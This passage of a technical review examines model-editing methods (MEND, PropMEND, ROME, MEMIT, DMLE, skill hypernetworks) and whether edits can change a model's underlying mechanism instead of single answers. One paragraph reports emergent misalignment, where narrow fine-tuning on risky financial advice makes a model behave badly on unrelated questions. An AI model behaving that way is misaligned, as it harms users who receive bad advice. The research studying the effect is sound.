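Suppose someone trained a MEND-style editor for the classifier that tells cows from camels by the ground, and used it to correct the photograph of a cow on a beach. A weight change could bring the edit loss, L_e, close to zero either by correcting only this photograph and its cropped and brightened copies or by making the classifier rely on the animal's shape. The shape-based change would also correct many other photographs, but no term in the outer loss measures them, so training would not favor that change.

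This follows from the formula for L_e, but it doesn't rule out broad changes. L_e is the same for both solutions, so training could produce the broad one if it were easier to reach. MEND's edits do often spread further than they should, as when a correction about the Astra made a model name Opel as the maker of the Golf. But that kind of spread only makes the model give the same new answer to more questions, and it would need a different answer for each question to get them right for a better reason.

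### What a broad edit costs

The outer loss is L = c_e L_e + L_loc, where Mitchell and colleagues set c_e to 0.1. Suppose an edit raises the probability of the new answer to a reworded question from 0.6% to 90%. This lowers L_e by 5 and the outer loss by 0.5. Suppose the edit also shifts the model's outputs on 30% of locality examples by 2 nats each. A nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms, and a shift of about 2 nats occurs when the probability of "true" for an unrelated claim falls from 99% to 12%. These shifts raise L_loc by 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, which is more than the 0.5 reduction, so the outer loss is higher than with no edit.

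The table extends this calculation to narrower edits and to a c_e of 1.0, the value used in a later medical study. A negative number is an improvement.

| Edit | Fall in L_e | Locality examples shifted by 2 nats | Change in outer loss, c_e = 0.1 | Change in outer loss, c_e = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow | 5 | 0% | −0.5 | −5.0 |
| Fairly broad | 5 | 10% | −0.3 | −4.8 |
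| Broad | 5 | 30% | +0.1 | −4.4 |

At c_e = 0.1, an edit of this kind stops being worthwhile when it shifts a quarter of the locality examples. At c_e = 1.0, even the broad edit is far better than none, but the narrow edit beats the broad one by 0.6 in both columns. A larger c_e can make a broad edit better than no edit, but never better than a narrow edit with the same L_e.

The CIFAR-10 box experiment shows roughly how many outputs a change of mechanism can alter. On images with a matching box, fine-tuned models that still relied on the box scored over 98%, while the CBFT model, which ignored it, scored 71.5%, so at least a quarter of the answers differed. If these images were the locality examples and the penalty were 2 nats for each changed answer, it would cancel the whole gain of 0.5. Drawdown would also rise, because a model that ignores a perfectly reliable cue loses accuracy wherever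 the cue is present.

The penalty is not always so large, because it depends on how often the old and new mechanisms disagree on the locality examples. On the 1,000 original photographs of cows and camels, switching from ground to shape changes no answers. If 5% of a larger collection showed an animal on unusual ground, and the locality examples came from that collection, the penalty would be about 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, leaving a net gain of 0.4. When the mechanisms rarely disagree, the penalty is a minor obstacle compared with the lack of any reward for the broad change.

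L_loc also penalizes corrections. If the locality examples included a second cow on a beach, correcting the model's prediction for it would raise L_loc as much as an equally large change that spoiled a right answer. An engineer could avoid this by choosing only locality examples on which the old and new mechanisms should agree, such as cows on grass and camels on sand, but would then have to know what was wrong with the model before training the editor.

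### One correction fits many rules

Two animals and two kinds of ground make four kinds of photograph. A rule assigns "cow" or "camel" to each kind, so there are 16 possible rules. Correcting the answer for cows on sand leaves eight of them. The table shows what happens if the correction spreads to every cow on sand and, in keeping with the locality penalty, no other answer changes.

| Photograph | Original classifier | After the local edit | Classifier that relies on shape |
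|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | Cow | Cow | Cow |
| Cow on sand | Camel | Cow | Cow |
| Camel on sand | Camel | Camel | Camel |
| Camel on grass | Cow | Cow | Camel |

The edited classifier outputs "camel" only for a camel on sand. It now uses shape, but it still relies on the ground, so it mislabels camels on grass. The correction contained no information about camels on grass, and the locality penalty would apply to any change in their predicted label.

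Ye and colleagues make a general version of this argument for language models. A language model that writes one token at a time is a collection of conditional probabilities, one for each possible next token after each possible prefix. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities along the way:

P(x₁, …, x_n) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_n | x₁, …, x_{n−1})

Training checks these probabilities only after prefixes that occur in the data. Two models that differ only in how they continue a prefix that never occurs therefore have exactly the same loss, so the data can't determine which is right. Statisticians call such a model *non-identifiable*.

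An edit is an extreme case, because its data may be a single sentence, such as "The prime minister of the UK is Andy Burnham". The question "In which year was the British prime minister born?" does not appear in that data. Infinitely many models fit the sentence perfectly, and some continue the question with "1970" while others continue it with something else. Ye and colleagues conclude that fitting the edit does not directly guarantee how the model will continue the question.

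The choice between the candidates depends on *inductive bias*, any tendency of a learning procedure to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The bias comes partly from the original model's weights and partly from the editor. ROME, for example, produces only solutions that change one layer.

Even minor engineering choices can matter. MEMIT and many of its successors use a large step size, 0.5, when searching for a new internal vector, then shrink the vector if it becomes too long. Ye and colleagues found that this produces vectors unlike those the model normally uses. When they reduced the step size to 0.01, ordinary MEMIT outperformed MEMIT-LTI, a version with extra constraints designed to prevent overfitting, on every measure in their comparison. Both step sizes fit the edits about equally well but led to different behaviour on other questions.

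The identifiability argument shows that success depends on a suitable bias, but not that success is unlikely. It applies equally to paraphrases, which are also absent from a one-sentence edit, yet ROME's edits reached 99% of paraphrases on Llama in the same study. It also applies to ordinary training, since most questions people ask a chatbot never appeared word for word in its training data. Whether MEND can change a mechanism therefore depends on whether its bias favours the right rule among those that fit the correction.

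### A bias learned from facts

Ye and colleagues describe three ways to address the problem. Engineers can add the missing questions to the data, build a bias by hand from knowledge of the network's internals, as in ROME and MEMIT, or train a hypernetwork to learn a good bias. They place MEND in the last group and warn that it faces a "garbage in, garbage out" problem, because such training needs many high-quality edited models as examples, which are hard to obtain.

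MEND's outer loss evaluates edited models that MEND itself produces during training, so MEND needs only sample edits with test questions that show how each change should spread. A translation program can generate these questions automatically for paraphrases. For a mechanism, someone would have to collect inputs that look different but share a cause of error, and do so for many mechanisms.

The corrections in Mitchell and colleagues' training data have no underlying reason that would also apply to other inputs. In the fact-checking data, a virtual coin toss decides whether the new label for a claim is "true" or "false". In the other two datasets, the new answers are merely plausible ones from another model. The editor therefore can't learn to look for an underlying reason.

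Supplying several related corrections at once would be of limited help, because MEND processes each one separately before adding up the weight changes. Its editor network never compares two corrections to find what they have in common. Adding the changes can still bring out a shared cause to some extent. If 100 corrections all push the weights partly in one direction, that part accumulates, while unrelated parts tend to cancel. Ordinary fine-tuning on the 100 corrections has the same advantage.

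In their later paper on SERAC, Mitchell and colleagues suggest a different explanation for the failures of MEND and similar editors. They call gradients "an impoverished signal for model editing". They hypothesize that a network may use partly separate weights for different inputs, so the gradient for one question may contain little information about a distantly related one. If this is right, better training data would not help MEND much, because the editor's input would lack the necessary information.

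### Why rank-one updates are not too small

Each token contributes only a rank-one change to MEND's update, but even a rank-one change alters a layer's output for every input that isn't perpendicular to ũ. Rank limits how many independent directions an update can act on, not how many inputs it affects, so the low rank of MEND's updates doesn't show that they are too small to change a mechanism.

One rank-one update can even make a layer ignore a cue completely. Suppose the layer's input carries the cue along a single direction c, a vector of length 1. Replace the weight matrix W with

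W′ = W − (Wc)cᵀ

For any input v, the new output is W′v = W(v − (c · v)c), which is what the old layer would produce if the cue were first removed from the input. When c picks out the first number in the input, the update sets the first column of W to zero. The added matrix is an outer product, like MEND's update for a single token. A real network may carry a cue along several directions and through several layers, so one such update may not be enough, but a MEND edit combines many.

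Experiments with *LoRA adapters* also contradict the claim about size. A LoRA adapter is a low-rank matrix that engineers train and add to a frozen weight matrix. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained rank-one adapters for the language model Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The adapters had less than 0.03% as many weights as the model. The table shows the percentage of problems the model solved with the adapters, and after fine-tuning all its weights instead, on three sets of mathematics and science problems.

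| Test | Original model | Rank-one adapters | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| MATH500 | 83.4 | 91.0 | 92.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0 | 58.1 | 59.1 |

Rank-one updates were enough to make the model reason step by step before answering, which is a broad change in behaviour. Ward and colleagues made these updates with adapters, which achieved 73 to 90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning. However, they adapted 448 matrices, far more than MEND edits. The model may also have been able to reason this way already, in which case the adapters only made it do so more often.

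A single adapter can also have broad effects. In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a 2025 experimental setup that produces this effect in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with one rank-one adapter. The training data can be as narrow as risky financial advice. The adapter's scaling factor is 256, which is high enough that its effect on the layer can be large despite its low rank. *An Emergent Mirage* questions how robust the phenomenon is, but even a fragile effect this broad shows that low rank does not keep a change narrow.

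Emergent misalignment also bears on the argument from identifiability, because narrow data leaves a model's other behaviour undetermined. Fine-tuning could in principle have taught the model to give bad financial advice and changed nothing else. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for such solutions by varying how the learning rate changed during training. They found no strong run that fitted the narrow data equally well and left the model better behaved elsewhere. They could also partly predict how the misalignment would vary from question to question, using the model's internal vectors from before the narrow fine-tuning. The original model's biases therefore seem to have shaped how the misalignment spread.

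So one narrow correction can sometimes cause a broad change without any editor. But in these experiments, nobody chose what form the broad change would take. Ordinary fine-tuning also has no term like L_loc, which would have penalized the spread during MEND's training.

### PropMEND changes the questions in the outer loss

If the objective is what limits MEND, then a different objective should produce different edits from the same kind of editor. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, tested this for the propagation of facts. They identify the structure of MEND's losses as a major limitation and replace the edit loss with an average over questions that follow from the new fact:

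L_e = −(1/P) Σ log p_edited(aᵢ | qᵢ)

Here q₁ to q_P are the derived questions, such as the one about the prime minister's birth year, and a₁ to a_P are their answers. The editor receives only the fact, and the edited model is graded on the derived questions. Liu and colleagues also compute the initial gradient from every token of the fact instead of only the answer, and edit somewhat lower layers.

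The first test of PropMEND used RippleEdits, the benchmark of facts that should change with an edit, and a version of Llama with 1 billion weights. In this test, standard MEND mostly taught the model to repeat the new answer. It raised accuracy from 11.6% to 64.5% on questions whose right answer appeared in the edited fact, but on the other questions it scored 8.2%, slightly below the unedited model's 9.2%. PropMEND scored 75.7% on the first group and 22.4% on the second.

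Many RippleEdits questions depend on obscure facts that a small model hasn't learned, so Liu and colleagues built a second dataset from well-known people, countries, animals and other subjects. Each edit is a short story about an invented person or company. In one, Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, spent most of his adult life in South Korea and moved to China after retiring. The edited model must then name the currency of the country where he was born. They trained the editor on 4,000 of these stories and varied whether the real-world subjects and the relations in the tests, such as "currency of", had appeared in that training. The table gives the percentage of derived questions that Qwen-2.5-1.5B answered correctly.

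| Method | Familiar subjects and relations | New subjects | New relations | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 8.0 | 6.8 | 10.5 | 9.1 |
| Story placed in the prompt | 63.1 | 59.4 | 58.6 | 51.9 |
| MEMIT | 16.0 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 9.6 |
| MEND, standard settings | 12.3 | 9.9 | 11.1 | 10.9 |
| MEND, trained on these stories | 9.1 | 8.9 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| PropMEND | 64.0 | 34.7 | 33.3 | 17.7 |
| PropMEND, scaled up | 98.5 | 42.2 | 42.9 | 17.8 |

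With familiar subjects and relations, PropMEND did about as well as putting the story in the prompt. Training standard MEND on the same stories did not help, so the choice of stories can't explain PropMEND's success. That version of MEND also lowered the model's accuracy on simple questions such as "What is the currency of the U.S.?" from 91% to 58%.

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment that changed only the outer-loss questions. In a smaller variant of PropMEND, which edited five layers, Liu and colleagues replaced the derived questions with paraphrases, as in MEND. Accuracy on simple questions hardly changed, but accuracy on familiar subjects and relations fell from 56.7% to 10.6%, close to the unedited model's 8.0%. Computing the gradient from the answer alone lowered the 56.7% only to 42.5%, and editing the last five layers instead lowered it to 41.2%. The input gradient and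 the choice of layers therefore matter, but much less than the outer-loss questions.

This also counts against the strong form of the idea that gradients contain too little information. PropMEND starts from a gradient, as MEND does, and its editor learned to extend the change to questions that the story never mentions. The fall to 42.5% is still consistent with a weaker form, since a gradient computed from more of the text gave better results.

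The last column of the table supports the worry about training data. When both the subjects and the relations were new to the editor, PropMEND's accuracy was only 17.7%, compared with 51.9% when the story was in the prompt. Liu and colleagues then made the hypernetwork about 20 times larger and trained it on 30,000 stories. Accuracy on familiar material became almost perfect, but accuracy on new subjects and relations was still only 17.8%. The editor seems to have learned to connect new facts to particular kinds of existing knowledge, but learned little about propagating facts in general.

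These results suggest that MEND's objective and training data limit it more than its hypernetwork design does. The evidence comes from tests on small models, with one edit at a time and short answers. In preliminary tests with long answers, PropMEND tended to make the model's writing worse.

Propagating a fact is different from changing a mechanism. After the edit, the model retrieves the currency of the United States in the same way as before. The edit only adds a link from Adam Jacobson to that country. The derived questions also concern invented people and companies, which rarely appear in random locality examples, so PropMEND could change the answers to all these questions without a large locality penalty. An editor that stopped a classifier from relying on backgrounds might not have this advantage.

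PropMEND suggests a way to train an editor for mechanisms. Each sample edit would correct one error caused by some cue, and the outer loss would measure whether the edit also corrects other errors caused by the same cue. The locality examples would be inputs where the cue should not affect the answer. The most important test would use a cue absent from training, and PropMEND's results with unfamiliar relations give reason to expect a large drop in performance there.

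### A hypernetwork trained on altered images

In *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained an image-model editor with an objective closer to this. They wanted to correct groups of related errors, such as volleyball photographs that a classifier labels as basketball. Their hypernetwork takes one misclassified image and selects which weights to change, from parts of three MLP layers in a 12-layer network. Ordinary gradient descent then changes them.

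Yang and colleagues created training examples by pasting a small patch from an unrelated picture onto a photograph. They varied the patch's position and size to imitate changes in background and surrounding objects. The outer loss is small if the edited model gives the altered image the same class probabilities that the original model gave the unaltered one. The editor thus learns from cases where the context changes but the answer should stay the same, which are much closer to an invariance than a paraphrased fact is.

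They also omitted MEND's penalty for changed outputs. Instead, the outer loss penalizes each part of the network that the hypernetwork selects, on the assumption that changing fewer weights will disturb fewer predictions. This assumption is only a rough guide, because changing a few weights can alter many answers, and the loss adds no further penalty when that happens.

Yang and colleagues report that their method balances generality and locality better than other methods on their benchmark. They count images as neighbours if the images belong to the same category or a similar group, so a successful edit should also correct other volleyball photographs. This target is broader than MEND's, but a classifier could meet it by learning more about volleyball while still relying on backgrounds for everything else.

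### An attempt to edit out stereotypes

No published experiment appears to have tested whether MEND can change a mechanism in the sense of *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) came fairly close in *Potential and Challenges of Model Editing for Social Debiasing*, where they used MEND and other editors to reduce stereotyping in LLaMA-2-7B. They took pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as "Arab people are rich" and "Arab people are poor", and kept the pairs in which the model gave the more stereotyped sentence a higher probability. With each edit, they tried to make the other sentence more probable. They trained MEND's editor on 1,162 such pairs, so its sample edits also targeted stereotyping.

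The table gives the percentage of single edits that made the less stereotyped sentence more probable than the stereotyped one, the percentage that made it more probable than every paraphrase of the stereotyped one, and the percentage that made its own paraphrases more probable than the stereotyped sentence and every paraphrase of it.

| Editor | Edited sentence beats stereotype | Edited sentence beats paraphrased stereotypes | Paraphrases of edited sentence beat all stereotyped versions |
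|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 40.0 | 44.0 | 1.7 |
| MEND | 91.7 | 81.4 | 6.2 |
| ROME | 95.8 | 94.6 | 5.0 |
| MEMIT | 94.2 | 88.2 | 3.1 |
| SERAC | 99.3 | 98.0 | 2.8 |

MEND reversed the preference in 92% of cases, but the reversal extended to rewordings of the preferred sentence in only 6%. The paraphrase test is very strict, because one improbable paraphrase is enough to fail it, and MEND did better on it than the other editors in the table. Still, most of the edits seem to have made one sentence more probable without changing what the model associates with the group.

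Yan and colleagues then made all 929 edits in sequence. MEND reduced the model's score on CrowS-Pairs, a separate test in which 50% means no preference for stereotypes, from 66.9% to 52.7%. But accuracy also fell from 69.1% to 50.7% on WinoGrande, a reasoning test with two options per question, and from 31.4% to 15.2% on the science questions of OpenbookQA. A model that chose at random would score about 50% on both CrowS-Pairs and WinoGrande, so the lower bias score may reflect general damage rather than the broad effect one would want. Constrained fine-tuning, which did almost no damage, reduced the bias score by only two points.

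Another of their experiments supports this. After MEND edits on race alone, the model preferred the less stereotyped sentence in 33% of the race pairs, 34% of the gender pairs, 27% of the religion pairs and 36% of the profession pairs. Yan and colleagues interpret such transfer as generalisation from one kind of bias to another. However, the race pairs, which MEND had edited, did no better than the rest. The test included only pairs that the unedited model had failed, so any disturbance that made its preferences more random would have raised all four scores.

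A more direct test would change only the group a sentence mentions and measure how much the model's probabilities for the rest of the sentence shift. The model would also have to keep its scores on the reasoning and science questions, to rule out general damage as the explanation.

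## Methods that aim at rules and broad behaviour

An engineer who knows why a model makes a class of errors can try to edit the cause instead of correcting the errors one by one. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to do this. Lubana and colleagues cite it among the editing methods they set aside, but its aim is close to theirs.

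### Making a classifier treat one thing as another

Suppose a classifier recognises cars partly by their wheels and fails on cars with wooden ones. The engineer takes one photograph of a car, marks the wheel and makes a copy in which the wheel is wooden. Running the copy through the network gives a key, the internal vector at the wheel's position just before a chosen layer. The original photograph gives a value, the vector at the same position just after that layer. The edit changes the layer so that the key for a wooden wheel produces the value for an ordinary one:

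W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹d)ᵀ

Here d is the main direction of the keys at the wheel's position, C sums kkᵀ over other keys, and an optimiser chooses the vector Λ. This is a rank-one update, and C limits side effects as it does in ROME. But ROME's key represents one subject, such as Michael Jordan, while this key represents a visual concept that appears in pictures of many classes. The update, which is computed without the label "car", should therefore affect trucks and scooters with wooden wheels as well as cars.

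Santurkar and colleagues first tested this on vehicles in snow. They took one photograph of a police van, replaced the road with a snow texture and edited an ImageNet classifier to treat snowy road as road. On real photographs from Flickr, the edit reduced errors for several kinds of vehicle, whereas fine-tuning on the same image did not help. The edit could have harmed classes that depend on snow, such as "ski". On 246 ordinary test images containing snow, accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a net loss of three images.

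In their second test, Santurkar and colleagues removed a spurious cue. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, labels many household objects "iPod" if someone attaches a piece of paper with that word written on it. The researchers used one picture to make the model treat the written word as a blank area, which corrected every such error in their test. Fine-tuning also corrected many of them, but the model then associated the word with the class used for fine-tuning or became worse at recognising real iPods.

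For a larger test, Santurkar and colleagues used software to find objects and surfaces in existing datasets and change their appearance, for example by making wheels wooden. Editing with three example pairs from one class often reduced errors in other classes by more than 20 percentage points, including for wood textures that the examples did not contain. Fine-tuning corrected errors in the example's own class but usually caused more errors than it fixed in other classes. The edits needed more data than the three pairs, because the researchers chose the layer and other settings using 30% of the remaining altered images, which included other classes.

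These edits generalise well beyond an equivalence neighbourhood of paraphrases. Editing a model to treat the written word "iPod" as blank comes close to a change of mechanism in Lubana and colleagues' sense, since the model's answers no longer depend on whether the word is there. After the snow edit, by contrast, the classifier treats snow as road but may still use the road as evidence of a vehicle. An edit of this kind can extend a bad rule to new inputs as easily as it can remove one. If the classifier that answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand were edited to treat sand as grass, it would label every cow on sand correctly but mislabel every camel on sand.

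### Switching off the parts behind an error

Santurkar and colleagues' method requires the engineer to mark the concept in a picture. The method in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) instead starts from examples of the behaviour and searches for the components responsible. In the image classifier ResNet-50, these components are 22,720 convolutional filters, small pattern detectors that the network applies across an image.

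For each image, they set a random 5% of the filters to zero and recorded how far the correct class's score was ahead of the highest wrong one. They repeated this 100,000 times and fitted a linear regression to score each filter's contribution to that image's prediction. These filter scores predicted the effect of switching off new random sets of filters with a correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.34 for the best alternative. To edit the model, they set to zero the filters that harmed predictions on a target set of images much more than on a reference set. To make the model forget a class, they removed the filters that helped it most.

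| Aim | Components set to zero | Accuracy measured on | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget the class "chain-link fence" | 8 of 22,720 | That class | 66 | 20 |
| Help the weakest group in Waterbirds | 210 of 22,720 | That group | 64 | 83 |
| Help the weakest group in CelebA | 26 of 22,720 | That group | 47 | 85 |
| Remove a planted cue | 25 of 2,306 | Images with the cue | 37 | 84 |

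Waterbirds and CelebA are standard tests of reliance on spurious cues, using pictures of birds and faces respectively. The CelebA edit reduced overall accuracy by 5%. The planted cue was a blue square that Shah and colleagues had added to half the airplane pictures in a training set, so that it disrupted the model's predictions for other objects. They needed only ten pairs of images, with and without the square, to find the 25 components. After the edit, the correlation between the model's outputs on paired images rose from 0.41 to 0.92. This correlation is nearly a direct measure of invariance to the square, and its rise shows that the square had lost most of its influence.

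The same procedure can also make a local edit. Given one picture of a ballpoint pen that the model had labelled "keyboard", it corrected the label by switching off three filters. The other images most affected also tended to show pen-like objects. The target examples determined how broad the edit was. Similarly, in PropMEND, the questions in the outer loss mattered more than the design of the hypernetwork.

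An edit built from artificial examples also worked on real ones. Shah and colleagues edited a CLIP model using pictures with words added by computer, and its accuracy on photographs of objects with real written labels rose from 54% to 86%. They switched off components to test whether their scores identified the right ones, and they don't recommend this as the best way to edit a model. Finer weight changes might do less harm.

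### One rule or three answers

A language model can state a rule of mathematics as a formula, describe it in words or apply it to numbers. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, tried to change all three together. They wrote false versions of 200 rules from mathematics and physics. The geometric mean of two numbers, for example, is the square root of their product, and the false rule makes it the square root of their sum:

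- The formula is G = √(a + b).
- The description is "taking the square root of the sum of the numbers".
- The instance is that the geometric mean of 16 and 9 is √(16 + 9) = 5. The true answer is 12.

Wang and colleagues used causal tracing, the technique used to choose which layer ROME edits, to find which layers each form of a rule depends on. In GPT-J, formulas and descriptions depended most on layers 2 to 4, and instances on layers 13 to 15. Two Qwen models had a similar pattern. In LLaMA-3-8B, the corresponding layers were 7 to 9 and 15 to 16.

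Their editor, DMLE, therefore makes two updates with MEMIT's method. One changes the early layers to fit the formulas and descriptions together, and the other changes the middle layers to fit the instances. The table compares DMLE with alternatives on two models. "Applies" is the percentage score for using the new rule on numerical problems, and "consistent" is the percentage score for expressing the rule correctly across all three forms.

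| Method | Qwen2-7B: applies | Qwen2-7B: consistent | LLaMA-3-8B: applies | LLaMA-3-8B: consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, one form at a time | 39.9 | 19.6 | 26.6 | 12.4 |
| Rule placed in the prompt | 50.6 | 29.1 | 38.6 | 28.0 |
| Three separate edits, same layers | 50.6 | 82.5 | 35.5 | 42.3 |
| Three separate edits, early and middle layers | 63.9 | 84.9 | 40.4 | 44.3 |
| DMLE | 64.6 | 87.6 | 41.2 | 45.9 |

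Across four models, DMLE beat the strongest alternative, which was always putting the rule in the prompt, by an average of 13.91 points on applying the rule and 50.19 on consistency. The consistency gap overstates DMLE's advantage, because the alternatives received one form of the rule at a time while DMLE received all three, and the test covered all three. On Qwen2-7B, making three separate edits in the same layers raised consistency from MEMIT's 19.6% to 82.5%, which accounts for 63 points of DMLE's 68-point lead over MEMIT.

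The choice of layers mattered more for applying the rule. Moving the instance edit to the middle layers and the other two edits to the early layers raised the score by 13 points on Qwen2-7B and 5 on LLaMA-3-8B. This is some evidence that tracing can guide the editing of rules, although Hase and colleagues found it a poor guide for editing facts. The gain might come from spreading the edits more widely rather than from matching each form to its own layers, so swapping the two groups of layers would be a stricter test.

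If a model stored the rule in one place, changing the formula would also change the worked answers. MEMIT's one-form edits come closest to testing this, and their consistency was only 11 to 20% across the four models. DMLE avoids this problem by supplying the answer for each form. On Qwen2-7B, it produced the new answer for 98% of the edited prompts but scored only 65% on applying the rule, so a model can often repeat the new rule without calculating with it. A model that had adopted the false rule would give 6 as the geometric mean of 25 and 11, even though no edit had mentioned those numbers.

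DMLE also changed other answers, with locality scores between 34 and 52%. On this evidence, it seems closer to making three coordinated edits than to changing one underlying rule.

### Hypernetworks that read instructions

Some newer hypernetworks take text as input, rather than a gradient as MEND's does, and produce a LoRA adapter in a single pass. Text-to-LoRA takes a task description. Doc-to-LoRA is trained to turn a document into an adapter that makes the model answer roughly as it would with the document in its prompt. A similar system, SHINE, uses the language model itself to process the document first.

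*LatentSkill* (2026) applies SHINE's design to skills, which are written procedures for tasks such as finding an object, cleaning it and putting it away. The hypernetwork first trained on about 171,000 skill documents from GitHub, learning to produce adapters that let the language model reconstruct each document. It then trained on 737 records of another model performing tasks. These records covered only eight skills. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. The household scores are percentages of tasks completed in a text-based simulation, and the shopping score is out of 100.

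| Method | Household tasks, familiar rooms | Household tasks, new rooms | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 43.6 | 47.0 | 10.3 |
| Skill in the prompt | 52.9 | 56.0 | 6.7 |
| Text-to-LoRA | 50.7 | 47.8 | – |
| LatentSkill | 74.3 | 69.4 | 23.9 |

The shopping result is the best evidence of breadth, because none of the task records involved shopping. The adapter more than doubled the model's score to 23.9, which is still low. Training on documents alone produced most of the gain, raising the score to 18.5. The household results are weaker evidence, since the new rooms contained the same kinds of task as the training records.

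The adapters' strength also has to be chosen carefully, because a large weight change can damage general ability even when it comes from a hypernetwork designed for broad skills. On household tasks in familiar rooms, success peaked at 74% with the adapter at 0.6 of its full strength. At 1.2 it fell to 23%, about half the score without an adapter, and in new rooms it fell to 8%.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Parametric Skills*, trained a similar hypernetwork on about 101,000 skill texts and examples of their use. On the household tasks, Qwen3-8B succeeded 93.4% of the time with the generated adapters and 75.9% with the skill in its prompt, but ordinary LoRA fine-tuning reached 91.2%. On SkillEval, a harder test in which the model works as a coding agent, fine-tuning scored higher than the generated adapters on two of the three models tested. Qwen3.5-4B scored 57.8 with the generated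 adapters and 58.6 without any skill. Unlike fine-tuning, a hypernetwork can turn a new skill into an adapter without further training, but Zhao and colleagues had to train a separate hypernetwork for each language model.

In *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*, Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov (2026) studied whether larger hypernetworks generalise better, but for facts rather than skills. They trained hypernetworks of different sizes to turn sets of facts from Wikidata into adapters. The loss followed a power law, L = axᵇ, where x is the size being varied and b is negative. Doubling the size of the language model cut the loss on new facts from familiar subject areas by about 14%, while doubling the hypernetwork's width cut it by 6%.

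The loss on reworded questions fell much more slowly. Doubling the hypernetwork's width cut it by only 2.5% for rewordings in three subject areas left out of training. If that trend continued, halving the loss would take a hypernetwork more than 200 million times as wide. Doubling the size of the language model was more effective, cutting the loss on these questions by 7% with the hypernetwork, compared with 6% with LoRA fine-tuning and 5% with full fine-tuning. These percentages describe how quickly each method improves with size, so they don't establish which is best at a given size.

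Combining several adapters is difficult, as it was with MEND's edits. In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave SHINE passages from a reading test and asked questions about them. With a separate adapter for each passage, the answers scored 56.8 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct ones. Adding together the adapters for five passages reduced the score to zero. A learned method of merging them scored 39.8 for five passages and 30.2 for ten.

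This may be partly because SHINE's adapters resemble one another. Their average cosine similarity was 0.89, against 0.14 for Doc-to-LoRA and almost zero for adapters fine-tuned on separate passages. Adding similar adapters together amplifies what they share, which can make the combined change far too strong. The shared part could be a general change that helps the model use whatever the adapter contains, but Yang and colleagues did not test what it does.

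These systems show that a hypernetwork can produce broad changes in behaviour when its training rewards them, but not that it can infer a broad rule from a single error, because its input text already describes the procedure to follow. A skill adapter is also added to the model, so removing it restores the original behaviour exactly.

### Removing an unwanted habit

MEND's edits against stereotypes may have lowered the model's bias score only because they damaged the model overall. A stronger test of a repair would check whether it carries over to outputs that the editor never used.

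Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and Petersen (2026), in *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics*, ran such a test on OmniLearned, a transformer that analyses jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. It can pick out jets that come from a particle called the W boson. Adding a single photon with a thousandth of the jet's momentum should make almost no difference, but at a setting that accepted 80% of these jets, it reduced the share accepted to 54%.

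The cause was that OmniLearned had learned to use a spurious cue, faint uncharged particles, to tell which dataset a jet came from. It had trained on several datasets, and one of them, JetClass-II, recorded fainter uncharged particles than another, JetClass. Adding one very faint photon to a JetClass jet lowered the model's probability for JetClass from 99% to 1.5%, and this disrupted its other predictions.

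Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues compared three repairs:

- In fine-tuning, they used a loss that penalised reactions to faint particles, changes to predictions on ordinary jets and changes in the response to real physical differences.
- For the second repair, they trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break internal vectors down into many simpler features. They found features that responded to the faint particles and removed those directions from the inputs of three attention heads, using a rank-one change for each.
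- For the third, language-model agents running Claude Opus 5.5 edited the weights directly, without gradients and with at most 50 queries to the model. The agents could ask what the repaired model should predict for any jet.

They then trained a new output layer on each repaired model to estimate a jet's mass, a task the repairs had not used. The last column gives the average shift in that estimate when they added one faint photon.

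| Repair | Share of the flaw remaining | Response to real physical changes | Parameters in the change | Shift in estimated mass (GeV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | – | 10.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.06 | 0.90 | 63,240 | 5.0 |
| Sparse autoencoders | 0.11 | 0.78 | 1,533 | 1.1 |
| Agents | 0.05 | 1.01 | 10,122 | 1.1 |

Fine-tuning removed nearly all of the flaw on the outputs used for the repairs, but about half of it came back on the new task. The other two repairs reduced the shift to less than that caused by a more energetic photon of 3 GeV, to which the model may properly respond. They apparently corrected the internal information that different tasks share, whereas part of fine-tuning's correction applied only to the outputs it was trained on.

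Neither of the more successful repairs was fully reliable. The autoencoder edit weakened the model's response to real physical changes by 22%, and in the largest version of OmniLearned it left 58% of the flaw. The error remaining after the agents' repairs varied up to threefold between runs. Agents given only a description of the flaw, without the desired predictions, did much worse. A simple filter that removed the faint particles before they reached the model left 1% of the flaw without changing any weights.

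Most of the agents' repairs worked much like that filter. They used a few units in an early layer to detect the faint particles and hide them from later layers, leaving the attention heads that had responded to them largely unchanged. The repaired model has a new mechanism by a behavioural definition, since it ignores a cue it used to rely on, but inside the network the repair resembles a wrapper around the old mechanism. The experiment did not test whether further training would bring the flaw back.

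### What the engineer has to supply

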